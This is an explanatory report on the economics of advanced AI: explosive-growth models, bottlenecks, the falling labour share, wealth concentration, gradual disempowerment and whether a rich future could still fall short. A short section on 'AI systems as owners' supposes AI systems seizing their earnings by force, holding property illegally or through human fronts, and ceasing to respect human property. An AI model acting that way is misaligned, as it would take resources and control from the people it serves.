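| Yearly output per dollar of capital | Growth if people save 20 percent | Growth if people save 50 percent |
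|---|---|---|
| $0.40 | 3 percent | 15 percent |
| $0.70 | 9 percent | 30 percent |
| $1.50 | 25 percent | 70 percent |

The top left figure is close to the present US economy, which produces about $29 trillion a year from a capital stock of roughly $70 trillion. Replacing every worker would not cause explosive growth if the new machines were as expensive, relative to their output, as existing capital. Explosive growth would also require people to save much more, or the machines to pay for themselves much faster. Saving half of output instead of a fifth would cut consumption by three eighths at first, but with 30 percent growth, consumption would recover within two years.

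AI workers might well be cheap enough. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, start from an estimate that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. At the hardware prices in their 2024 version, software as efficient as the brain would need about $15,000 of computing per worker. In their model, growth passes 30 percent a year if this cost is below $150,000 × *s*^(10/7), where *s* is the saving rate. At $15,000, a saving rate of 20 percent, normal for a Western country, is enough. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, the cost rises to $150,000 and explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices. But the price of computing has been halving about every two and a half years.

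This estimate leaves out robot bodies. Erdil and Besiroglu mention a price of about $100,000 for an industrial welding robot. If every AI worker needed one, people would have to save 83 percent of output under the same formula, or 56 percent if half of the AI workers did. Mass production would probably make robots cheaper, but these figures show how much the optimistic case depends on their price.

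### Automated research and explosive growth

Growth could also accelerate from year to year if machines did the research that improves technology. Trammell and Korinek describe this feedback with two relationships, in which ∝ means "is proportional to":

*Y* ∝ *A* × *K*^α

*g* ∝ *A*^(−β) × *K*^ξ

Here *Y* is output, *A* is the level of technology and *g* is now technology's growth rate. The exponents α and ξ measure how much extra capital raises output and speeds up research. The exponent β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as technology advances. If capital grows in step with output, *K* is proportional to *A*^(1/(1 − α)), and substituting this into the second line gives

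*g* ∝ *A*^(ξ/(1 − α) − β).

Growth explodes if ξ/(1 − α) is greater than β. Each improvement in technology then speeds up the next, both directly and by enlarging the economy, which can then pay for more research.

Suppose ξ is 1 and β is 3, which is close to what the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found for research in the US economy as a whole. If α is 0.5, every doubling of technology halves its growth rate. If α is two thirds, growth is steady. If α is 0.8, every doubling quadruples the growth rate. In that last case, if the first doubling took ten years, the second would take two and a half, and technology would become infinite in less than 14 years. The model must break down before that point, but technology could improve a great deal before it does.

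Erdil and Besiroglu arrive at almost the same threshold for α, 0.68. Capital's share of income, the usual measure of α, is about a third today. If machines could do all production, that share would rise to about 95 percent, because land and other natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income. Full automation would easily exceed the threshold, but partial automation might not.

The effects of automating research alone are less certain. While production still needs people, explosive growth requires ξ to be greater than β, and Bloom's estimate for the whole economy falls well short. Trammell and Korinek give reasons AI might do better. A company can copy its best AI researcher, whereas expanding a human research workforce tends to lower its average ability. Ideas have also run out more slowly in software and computer chips than elsewhere. By early 2026, the world's stock of Nvidia chips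 could support about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world, if AI software were as efficient as the brain. That stock has doubled about every ten months. Even a temporary burst of research could bring fully automated production closer.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models how progress in one field of research helps others. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5 percent automation of other research lead to infinite growth within six years. Bottlenecks do not prevent this as long as AI takes over tasks fast enough. Sceptics doubt that it will, so the simulation does not settle the dispute about timing.

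Some of the feedback would happen within AI development itself. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds that each of three feedback loops could sustain accelerating AI progress on its own: about 50 percent for better software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. Faster AI progress would raise living standards only once people used the AI to produce something they wanted.

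Research could still hit limits that more computing would not remove. Trammell and Korinek note that AI researchers may need data from ordinary economic activity, and the supply of that data grows only as fast as the economy. Inventors earn profits only until someone invents something better, so if new inventions arrived every few weeks, companies might have little reason to pay for the next one.

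In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), the think tank Foundation for American Innovation raises more fundamental doubts about the models. In Bloom's data, research productivity in the United States halves every 13 years, and the think tank expects the returns to research to keep falling. It also argues that growth in one industry doesn't necessarily spread to the rest. A pizzeria that reinvests its profits can make ever more pizza, but customers eventually want hamburgers, and ideas for making pizza may not help with those. People also have only 24 hours a day to enjoy what the machines make. These are good reasons to doubt that growth of 30 percent would last, but weaker reasons to doubt a golden age. The think tank itself expects a temporary speed-up that could be "quite dramatic".

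### Clancy and Besiroglu on bottlenecks

In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu estimated the odds of explosive growth, assuming AI that could do most or all human tasks. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's rate for at least a decade. Clancy put the odds at 10 to 20 percent, and Besiroglu put them at 65 percent.

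Clancy explained past growth with a simple model. Suppose machines take over 1 percent of research tasks each year, and the people they replace move to the remaining tasks, which gain 1 percent more workers. If innovation also becomes 1 percent harder each year, the two effects cancel out and growth stays at 2 percent. Growth can explode only if automation becomes much faster or machines take over every task.

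Besiroglu expected faster automation. Engineers used to design a new machine for each small part of a production process, whereas a single AI model can learn many tasks, and companies can make it more capable by paying for more computing. He also thought growth could explode even if people kept a quarter of all tasks, and estimated that automation could then raise output by a factor of 10 to 100.

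Erdil and Besiroglu's paper contains a formula for checking this. If AI does all but a share *f* of tasks at no cost, and all the people and equipment it frees move to the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of (1/*f*)^(1/(1 − σ)), where σ is again the elasticity of substitution. If *f* is a quarter, σ must be between about 0.4 and 0.7 to produce Besiroglu's range. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti use, output still rises about sevenfold. Over 25 years, that is 8 percent growth a year, which is far from explosive but more than fast enough for a golden age. The formula assumes that AI can do a practically unlimited amount of the tasks it takes over, and that displaced workers retrain easily. A slower or less complete transition would bring smaller gains.

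Clancy replied that companies have always had reason to automate their most expensive tasks, yet growth has not accelerated. The computing behind AI had also grown about 100-million-fold in a decade without visibly affecting growth. He expected "a billion little bottlenecks" to keep slowing AI down: missing data, crops that take a season to grow, licensing rules, audiences who want live performers, and rival companies or political parties whose AIs cancel out each other's efforts. He thought no single bottleneck would stop explosive growth, but together they probably would.

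Besiroglu partly answered most items on the list, but many of his answers assume very capable AI, and Clancy called a lot of them speculative. Clancy's historical evidence is not decisive either. Trammell and Korinek point out that a boom starting in automated research would give little warning in economic statistics, so the absence of a boom so far is weak evidence against a future one. Besiroglu and Clancy both expected AI to raise growth.

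### Energy, land, rules and experiments

Energy and land could support a much larger economy than today's. Sunlight delivers energy to the Earth's surface more than 5,000 times as fast as people use it, according to Trammell and Korinek. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that towns and other built-up areas cover about 1.5 percent of habitable land. If land use grew in step with output, output could grow somewhat less than a hundredfold before that land ran out. At 30 percent a year, even hundredfold growth would take less than 18 years, but it is far more than a golden age requires. Farms and forests need much of the same land, and few people would want to build on all of it.

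The more immediate problem is building power stations, grids and factories quickly enough. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, treats the power supply as a possible limit on American innovation. Erdil and Besiroglu answer worries about construction by pointing to China, whose economy grew by about 10 percent a year for long periods and once by about 15 percent. The Foundation for American Innovation objects that China was catching up from a much lower base, using technology that other countries had already developed.

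Governments might also restrict AI or keep people in certain jobs by law. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, because the economic and military rewards would be so large and training an AI of a given ability gets cheaper every year. Britain tried to stop skilled workers and textile machinery from leaving the country between the 1780s and the 1840s, but smugglers took them abroad anyway. That example is more relevant to the spread of technology between countries than to its use within them, since a hospital could not easily hide its use of an unlicensed AI surgeon. Besiroglu also suggested in the debate that AI could weaken workers' political power and leave those who profit from it to shape the rules. That might speed up growth, but it would make it less likely that most people benefited.

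Experiments take time as well. Besiroglu argued that companies could test hundreds of rocket designs at once instead of one after another, and that better simulations could replace some tests. Simulation works well in chip design, where engineers understand the physics. It is less reliable for the human body, and the effects of a treatment for ageing may take decades to appear however many trials run at once. Amodei accepts that such delays are unavoidable, so he forecasts a tenfold speed-up in biology rather than a hundredfold one.

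Erdil and Besiroglu think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI becomes able to do most or all work. Their estimate runs to 2100, so the chance of explosive growth within a generation must be lower, though a golden age could arrive without such growth.

### What the optimists say must go right

Amodei calls his essay a picture of the world if everything goes right with AI. Between them, he and the economists name these conditions:

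- People avoid the worst risks. Amodei sees these as the only obstacle to a fundamentally good future. Axios reports that he devoted a 2026 sequel to them and remains optimistic.
- Companies can trust AI to work without constant supervision. Erdil and Besiroglu note that people would otherwise have to stay in key positions and would hold back growth.
- Robots become cheap and skilled enough for most physical work.
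- Investors build enough chips, factories and power stations, and governments let companies use AI widely.
- Democracies keep a lead in AI, and their citizens defend their rights at home.
- Poor countries get the new treatments and technologies soon, and people agree to use them.
- Countries find a way to support people who can no longer earn a living from work.

The last condition matters most when growth is fastest. In most of the models that Trammell and Korinek review, machines that can fully replace workers push labour's share of income towards zero. Wages might still rise, because a tiny share of an enormous output can be a large amount, but they could also stagnate or fall. In that case, most people would become richer only if they owned some of the machines or received part of the income from them.

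## The case that most people would miss the gains

Output could rise many times over while most people gained little. If machines could do nearly all work, nearly all income would go to the owners of the machines, and most people own very little. Governments and companies might also care less about people whose work and taxes they no longer needed, which would make it harder for those people to claim a share of the gains.

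### Why workers' share has been stable

The labour share, the part of national income that pays for work, has been around 60 percent in the United States for over a century, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). Workers have kept this share because machines need people to run them. So as capital accumulates, each extra machine brings in less income and each worker becomes more valuable.

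The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) argue that he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that machines do not easily replace labour, at least in the US economy. That would change if AI and robots could do people's work. Extra robots would stay useful however many there already were, and the share of income going to their owners would climb towards 100 percent.

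Some people could still have jobs in such an economy, which requires only that capital is abundant and that machines can make everything people buy, or a close substitute. Trammell and Patel add that wages might even be very high. Their forecast is about inequality, not about whether most people would be poor.

### Who owns the capital

Wealth is much more concentrated than income. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital, and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income coefficient would rise to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient recorded for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

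Trammell and Patel expect the true figure to be even higher, because poorer people own capital that would gain less. About half the wealth of the poorest half of Americans is in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house near Kansas City does not help produce chips or robots. Shares in companies would gain much more, but the richest 1 percent own 54 percent of the publicly traded stock that US households hold, and the bottom half own 1 percent. Many of the fastest-growing AI companies do not sell shares to the public. Private companies' share of US corporate capital has risen from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent now.

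The gap could also widen each year. Large investors can pay for better advice and invest in private companies early. If their wealth grew by 12 percent a year and everyone else's by 10 percent, the ratio between the two would rise about 2.5-fold in 50 years and sixfold in a century. In the past, people without capital could catch up by working, but in a fully automated economy they could not.

Poor countries would have the same problem. On average, they have grown faster than rich ones for about 75 years, largely by importing equipment that makes their workers more productive. Once capital can produce without workers, Trammell and Patel expect this catch-up to slow or stop. Poor countries might still grow fast, but incomes would stay roughly in proportion to the capital each country started with. Oil and minerals would help only a little, since natural resources earn only a small part of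 world income and foreigners own much of the resources in developing countries.

Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026) replies that a labour share of zero is an extreme case. Investors keep adding machines only while the return covers the value they lose each year, plus perhaps 3 to 5 percent for waiting. Fast progress makes machines obsolete, and the most advanced AI hardware might lose 30 percent of its value a year. New machines would then have to earn at least 33 percent a year, however many already existed. If returns fell below that, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital receiving 70 or 80 percent of income. This is a good reason to doubt that labour's share would reach zero, but a weaker one to doubt that inequality would soar, because capital's share would still have about doubled. Obsolescence also slows accumulation only while machines keep improving.

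### A smaller share of a larger economy

Workers' total pay can rise even as labour's share of income falls. Suppose an economy produces 100 units, of which workers receive 60. If output rises twentyfold and the labour share drops to 5 percent, workers receive 5 percent of 2,000 units, which is 100. Their total pay has risen by two thirds, while capital income has risen from 40 units to 1,900.

| Output | Labour share falls from 60 percent to | Total pay | Capital income |
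|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 20 percent | 0.67 times | 4 times |
| 5 times | 20 percent | 1.7 times | 10 times |
| 20 times | 20 percent | 6.7 times | 40 times |
| 20 times | 5 percent | 1.7 times | 48 times |
| 20 times | 3 percent | No change | 49 times |

If the twentyfold rise took 25 years, output would grow by almost 13 percent a year. If labour's share of output fell to 5 percent by the end of that period, total pay would grow by about 2 percent a year, its usual rate, so people who lived on wages would see only modest gains.

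Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) makes a similar calculation over ten years, comparing workers' total pay with what it would have been at 2 percent growth. If AI raises growth to 5 percent, the labour share can fall to about 45 percent before workers earn less than they would have. At 10 percent growth, it can fall to 28 percent. If it fell further, to 22.9 percent, a transfer of 5.3 percent of national output would make up the difference. That is manageable, but it would only bring workers as a group back to the old trend. Giving most people a golden age would take far more, and the total doesn't show the large losses for some workers.

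### When wages fall

The more closely machines resemble workers, the more likely wages are to fall. Trammell and Korinek compare the arrival of humanoid robots with immigration. If the robots had the same mix of skills as the existing workforce, wages would end up unchanged once investors had built enough equipment for everyone. If the robots were better at some jobs than others, people in the jobs robots did best might earn less, but total human pay would rise because people could specialise in the other jobs.

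This comforting result fails if investors stop building equipment for people. In one model that Trammell and Korinek describe, robots make some goods on their own, while people make others using equipment. When robots become more efficient, investors put their money into robots, and each worker has less equipment to work with. The wage *w* then follows

*w* ∝ *B* × *A*^(−α/(1 − α)),

where *A* is the efficiency of robots, *B* is the productivity of workers and α is capital's share of income in the part of the economy that employs people. If α is one third, each doubling of robot efficiency cuts wages by about 29 percent, unless workers' own productivity rises by at least 41 percent to make up for it.

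Robots would also compete with people for land and raw materials. If natural resources earn 5 percent of income and all technical progress goes into machines, wages still rise in Trammell and Korinek's formula unless the elasticity of substitution between workers and machines is above 20. Today it is about 1 or less. Machines would have to be almost perfect substitutes for workers to push it above 20, but AGI with good enough robots might be.

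Wages could rise for years before falling. While machines take over only some tasks, people move to the rest, where their work becomes more valuable. Trammell and Korinek report a 2024 simulation by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which wages climb as automation spreads, then drop and stay low once machines can do everything. How low depends on details that nobody can measure yet. Rising wages in a partly automated economy would be poor evidence that wages would stay high in a fully automated one.

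Losses could start earlier for office workers. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models the United States up to 2030. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and output is 32 percent higher than it would have been without AI. The labour share falls from 60 to 45 percent. Workers' total pay, which is output multiplied by the labour share, therefore barely changes, and almost all the extra output goes to owners of capital. Wages in cognitive jobs, such as software engineering, end up 11.5 percent lower than they would have been without AI, and nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Wages in other jobs, such as electrical work, end up 34 percent higher, partly because the model leaves out rapid progress in robotics.

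Korinek and colleagues do not estimate how likely this scenario is, and the labour market does not yet resemble it. In August 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab reported no widespread displacement of workers, though the employment gap it links to AI had widened to 19 percent for young workers.

### AI systems as owners

Everyone in the argument so far assumes that people own the machines. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, also consider what would happen if AI systems controlled their own earnings. Companies might give them this control because it raised profits, or the systems might take it by force. The systems could hold property through a new legal status, through human fronts, or illegally.

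AI systems that reinvested what they earned would build up capital alongside people. Suppose they started with 1 percent of the economy and their part grew by 20 percent a year, while the human part grew by 2 percent. They would have about 37 percent of the economy after 25 years and about 97 percent after 50. People would be no poorer than on the old trend, and inequality among them might even be fairly low, but they would have received none of the extra growth. They could then become poorer in absolute terms if the two parts of the economy competed for energy, land and minerals, or if the AI systems stopped respecting human property.

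Growiec and colleagues present this as one scenario among several, and most of their paper is about policies for a world where people stay in charge. In their main scenario for highly capable AI, the money eventually goes to the owners of chips and robots. Software can copy itself onto any unused chip, so it becomes plentiful, and its share of income shrinks after an initial surge. A country that owned few chips would be in much the same position whether foreigners or AI systems took the profits.

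### States and companies that no longer need people

People who lost their wages could still vote for a share of the profits, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they would keep enough influence to get it. People influence governments and markets partly through deliberate acts such as voting, boycotts and strikes, and partly because companies need staff and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate how much this dependence has kept institutions serving human interests, because nobody has ever seen it disappear.

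Competition could remove people's influence without anyone planning it. A company that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that let AI make faster decisions. Workers and employers who expected AI to take over a skill would stop investing in it, making people even less competitive. Companies that profited from automation could spend some of their profits lobbying for rules that favoured more automation. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this unplanned loss from a deliberate seizure of power by people or AI systems.

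AI could disempower people to different degrees. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer through investments or public payments while AI systems make more and more of the economy's decisions. This could look like a golden age for a time. In absolute disempowerment, people in a booming economy struggle to afford food, land or energy because AI systems outbid them.

In *The intelligence curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) make the same case from the point of view of governments. A state that relies on income tax gains when its citizens become more productive, so it has a reason to build schools, roads and reliable courts. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies would lose that reason. Parents might still want human teachers, but the government would gain nothing from paying them. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up only 11.5 percent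 of revenue in the average rich country in 2022, and a sharp rise in that figure would be a warning sign.

Both accounts cover how people would fight back in less detail. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, points out that the feedback in *Gradual Disempowerment* only makes things worse. In the past, people have reacted to new technology by organising and demanding new laws, and the expectation of mass unemployment could set off a major conflict long before AI replaced most workers. Kulveit and colleagues had already answered part of this objection, since they expect AI to make organising harder. Jedlička is probably right that a smooth, unopposed slide is unlikely, but a struggle would not necessarily end with the gains more widely shared, and he himself expects history to branch in several directions.

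### The evidence from oil states

Oil and mineral exporters are the closest existing test, because their governments can raise money without taxing many people. On average, countries rich in natural resources have grown more slowly and had more poverty than countries with more varied economies. Economists call this the resource curse.

Countries vary widely around the average. The Intelligence Curse quotes the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both countries were desperately poor in the 1970s, both have lived under long-ruling autocrats, and both earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the president's circle kept most of the money. Eibl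 and Hertog think oil-rich autocrats spend on the public mainly when they fear a revolt. The Intelligence Curse argues that AI surveillance and armed drones could remove that fear.

Norway avoided the curse. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the happiest and richest in the world. Norway had been a stable democracy with an honest civil service for decades before it found oil. This fits a 2019 study, cited by Drago and Laine, in which Masi and Ricciuti found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

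For AI, this evidence is encouraging but limited. Many rich countries would already be established democracies when AGI arrives, as Norway was when it found oil. But Norway gets only about 30 percent of its government revenue from oil, so it still depends on a skilled, taxpaying population. Even the most oil-dependent states need people to run the wells, ministries and army. No country has yet tested whether democracy can last when the state needs hardly anyone's work. Drago and Laine's example of the Democratic Republic of Congo is weaker evidence, because the country's $24 trillion of minerals is still in the ground and decades of conflict have done much to keep it poor.

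### The economists' letter

More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, released a short open letter on 13 July 2026. Its organisers, Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham, presented it in Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026). The letter warns that AI could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It mentions large-scale job losses and major gains in living standards, and calls for institutions that steer AI towards complementing people.

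The letter does not mention concentrated wealth, but Agrawal said separately that political and economic choices would decide whether AI raised living standards broadly or severely concentrated wealth. Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) reported two days later that the letter had nearly 2,000 signatures, from the left-leaning Paul Krugman to the right-leaning Tyler Cowen. The organisers got such broad support by keeping the wording vague, so the letter shows that many economists take the danger seriously, but not that they expect most people to miss the gains.

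The Stanford economist John Cochrane mocked the idea that officials should act before they understood the problem, and said he was glad nobody had steered the steam engine. Daron Acemoglu, who signed, replied that AI companies were already steering AI, because building AGI amounted to a plan to displace people from meaningful work.

### Cheaper goods

Consumers have often gained more from new technology than its owners have. Trammell and Patel note that railway companies kept only a small part of the growth they made possible, and that most of it went to people who bought and sold goods that had become cheaper to transport. People who buy legal advice, software or tutoring could gain from AI in the same way.

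How much this helps depends on what stays expensive. Suppose a household spends 60 percent of its income on things that AI makes almost free and 40 percent on housing, energy and other things that don't get cheaper. With the same pay, it could afford 2.5 times as much of everything. If the price of the other things doubled because AI companies wanted the same land and energy, it could afford only 1.25 times as much. Cheap goods also do little for someone with no income. Economists already adjust for prices when they calculate real wages, so a forecast that real wages will fall takes lower prices into account.

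### Demand for human services

People may keep paying for human work that machines could do. Korinek suggests childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the supervision of AI. Trammell and Korinek note that spending on horses and sailing boats has never approached zero, even though engines replaced both.

Horses are a discouraging comparison for workers, though. If total spending on human work stayed constant while output rose twentyfold, workers' share of income would fall to 3 percent and they would gain nothing. Pay would keep up with output only if rich people spent a steady share of their growing incomes on human services, which they might. Growiec and colleagues find that workers' share eventually recovers if some essential tasks always need a person. Trammell and Patel expect people to accept close substitutes made by machines in most cases, but nobody knows how attached rich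 consumers would be to human nurses, waiters or musicians.

### Votes

Trammell and Patel think full automation would in some ways make it easier to share wealth. Governments would no longer have to let people keep high incomes to encourage hard work, and voters tend to see inherited capital as less deserved than wages. But investors could move their capital abroad to escape taxes, so countries would need to cooperate on redistributing income.

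All of this depends on democracy surviving. Some political economists believe democracy spread because factory workers could organise and stop production. If so, voters could lose their power along with their jobs, and a ruler with a robot army would not need popular support. Trammell and Patel answer that power can also come from the ability to do damage, which AI might spread by making weapons easier to build. A reader commenting on their essay objects that this would give governments a reason to control their populations more tightly. This objection is strong, and Norway is a better argument for optimism because its institutions were in place before the oil money arrived. Voters would have their best chance of securing a share of the gains from AI while companies still needed their labour and governments still needed their taxes.

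## The case that a rich and free world could still fall far short

*No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill) argues that people might avoid catastrophe, share the gains from AI widely and stay free, yet still end up with only a small fraction of the value they could have had. *Better Futures* (MacAskill 2025), from the same series, concludes from this that making good futures better deserves roughly as much priority as preventing human extinction.

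### Measuring a future by gambles

Moorhouse and MacAskill start from the best feasible future, one so good that a well-informed observer would give only a 1 in 10,000 chance to anything better. They assign this future a value of 1 and extinction with no worthwhile successors a value of 0. A eutopia has a value of at least 0.9, and a "mostly-great" future at least 0.5.

Gambles fix the values in between. If a guaranteed future *F* is exactly as good as a chance *p* of the best feasible future and a chance 1 − *p* of extinction, then

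*v*(*F*) = *p*.

Someone who thinks a guaranteed golden age is as good as a 30 percent chance of the best feasible future and a 70 percent chance of extinction values the golden age at 0.3. Anyone who thinks a golden age would fall short of "mostly great" has to accept that a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than a guaranteed golden age. Moorhouse and MacAskill concede that this is not intuitively obvious. They also distinguish what is better from what people may do, so someone could think the gamble is better and still think it very wrong to take that risk on everyone's behalf.

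### Common-sense utopia

Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a world they call "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live at any one time, on Earth or beyond, all very happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. They can choose among many cultures, they bargain instead of going to war, and they have restored the natural world. Animals and digital beings hardly suffer. Most people would probably call this close to ideal, but Moorhouse and MacAskill think it could have grave flaws that its inhabitants would never notice.

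A rich and free world might be far too small. Population ethics compares populations of different sizes, and on its "total view" the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. A flourishing galaxy could then be worth billions of times as much as a flourishing solar system. Nobody in the smaller world would complain, because the missing people would never have existed. But a larger population could also make the world worse on "critical-level" views, which count only the welfare above some positive threshold in each life and subtract any shortfall. A huge population of happy digital beings could have this effect if their lives were so short that each fell below the threshold.

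Digital minds raise a similar problem. They would probably far outnumber biological people. If people owned them as they own software today, the minds might have much worse lives than they could have had, even without suffering, and switching them off might amount to death on an enormous scale. If they had full rights, including the vote, they might soon outvote humanity, which would be a disaster if human values have some special importance. Past victims of discrimination won rights partly by protesting and striking. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the sequel to the essay, points out that the 70 billion land animals slaughtered in factory farms each year cannot do that. Digital minds might not protest either, because designers could make them enjoy their servitude.

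A technologically advanced society could also act on the wrong account of welfare. It might fill the world with blissful but passive minds when other goods matter too. Or it might spend resources on art and achievement that could have supported far more bliss, when only pleasure matters.

The division of space could also matter, because the first settlers of other star systems might gain permanent control of nearly everything humanity could ever reach. A first-come rule could leave it all with a few people, while equal shares might go to people who would waste them. Some environmentalists would want most of the cosmos left as a nature reserve, which others would consider an immense loss. Even a choice that looks technical, such as the discount rate, could matter a great deal. A society that discounted the future by 2 percent a year would value a benefit 350 years away at about a thousandth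 of the same benefit now, and might use up resources that later generations could have used better.

Moorhouse and MacAskill support this with examples from history and the present. Most people since the rise of farming have lived in societies that accepted slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishments, and even the victims did not always see these as wrong. Today, cosmopolitans can point to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases, opponents of abortion to more than 70 million abortions a year, and socialists to extreme inequality. These critics disagree with one another, but each thinks the world has lost much of its potential value to a moral mistake. The record is good evidence that a society can overlook serious wrongs, but weaker evidence about common-sense utopia, whose description already rules out war, misery and cruelty to animals. Its remaining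 flaws would have to come from more disputed parts of ethics.

### Value as a product of factors

Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so one flaw could ruin an otherwise excellent world. If six factors score 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. Similarly, a person with good health, friends and money but severe depression may have a life much closer to average than to excellent.

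In their simplest model, *N* independent factors are each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The chance that the product exceeds one half is

1 − ½ × (1 + ln 2 + (ln 2)²/2! + … + (ln 2)^(*N* − 1)/(*N* − 1)!).

With three factors, this is 1 − ½ × (1 + 0.693 + 0.240), or about 3.3 percent.

| Number of factors | Average value of the future | Chance of more than half the maximum |
|---|---|---|
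| 1 | 0.50 | 50 percent |
| 2 | 0.25 | 15 percent |
| 3 | 0.13 | 3.3 percent |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.08 percent |

The table uses the theoretical maximum as its standard, which is stricter than the essay's definition. With five factors, even the best feasible future scores about 0.64, and only about 0.6 percent of futures reach half that score.

The results depend heavily on what we assume about the scores. If all five factors always had the same score, perhaps because a society's wisdom determined how well it did on every one, 13 percent of futures would exceed half the maximum. If each factor fell somewhere between 0.8 and 1, the average future would score 0.59, and even the worst would score 0.33. The model therefore shows how a few bad scores can ruin a future, but it gives no evidence about how likely bad scores are.

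*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical post on the series, objects that the model's factors cannot fall below zero, although people could easily create futures worse than extinction. Allowing negative scores would not fix this, because the product of two negative factors is positive. The post also points out that with hundreds of factors, an average future might have only 10^−20 of the value of a near-best one. Improving the future would then matter more than survival even if attempts to improve it almost never worked. This extreme implication is a reason to use the model only as an illustration.

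### Fussy and easygoing views

Moorhouse and MacAskill also compare families of moral views. They call a view "fussy" if mostly-great futures are very unlikely by its standards (say, below 1 percent) unless people try harder than they do today to find out what is best and bring it about. On an "easygoing" view, many different futures come close to the best.

The simplest fussy views are linear, meaning that twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. Humanity could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, so on a linear view, an ideal society that filled the Milky Way and left the rest unused would achieve about one 20-billionth of the best feasible value. Using the other galaxies well would also be hard if the best uses of resources are far better than the others. Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect that they are, partly because people report extreme differences between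 experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, though Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt he meant it literally. In one preliminary survey, more than half of the respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense. These reports all come from humans, so they are weak evidence of what other minds could feel.

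Linear views have the ugly consequence that a 1 in 100,000 chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is far better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia in one solar system. Putting a ceiling on the value of the whole universe, so that each further happy world adds less, would do little to avoid this. The universe is probably so large, and contains so many other civilisations, that humanity can change its total value only slightly. Over such a small range, value would still rise almost in proportion to the number of happy worlds humanity adds.

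The ceiling could instead apply to the difference humanity makes. Suppose one unit of good is the amount in a common-sense utopia around one star, one unit of bad cancels it, and *G* and *B* are the totals of each. One simple formula with a ceiling is

*V* = *G*/(1 + *G*) − *B*/(1 + *B*).

A single common-sense utopia now scores 0.5, which counts as mostly great. If a civilisation settles all 10^22 stars within reach and all but one go well, the good adds almost exactly 1 and the bad subtracts 0.5, so the result is no better than the single utopia. If ten stars go badly, the value falls to 0.09. Without a ceiling on the badness of suffering, the requirement for a mostly great future would be even stricter.

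If people subtract the bad from the good before applying the ceiling, the formula becomes (*G* − *B*)/(1 + *G* − *B*), and ten bad stars make almost no difference. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that this view is probably easygoing, but they think it has serious problems. A universe with a million galaxies of misery and exactly enough good elsewhere to cancel it scores 0, the same as extinction, but adding one happy solar system raises it to 0.5. If bad futures have no lower limit, a small chance of a terrible one could also make extinction look preferable.

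| Moral view | What a mostly-great future would take |
|---|---|
| Value proportional to resources | Most reachable galaxies, almost all put to nearly the best use |
| Ceiling on the value of the universe | Practically the same |
| Ceiling on humanity's contribution, with good and bad counted separately | Almost nothing bad anywhere |
| Ceiling on humanity's contribution, after subtracting bad from good | A modest surplus of good |

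A person who cannot choose between these views might average them. In an example from the essay, common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on a linear view and 0.8 on each of two views with a ceiling. If all three are equally likely, the average is 0.53, which would make common-sense utopia mostly great. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject this way of averaging because discoveries about the size of the universe would change how much linear views count in familiar decisions. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Under this method, anyone who learned this should have cut the influence of linear views on such decisions to less than a billionth of what it had been.

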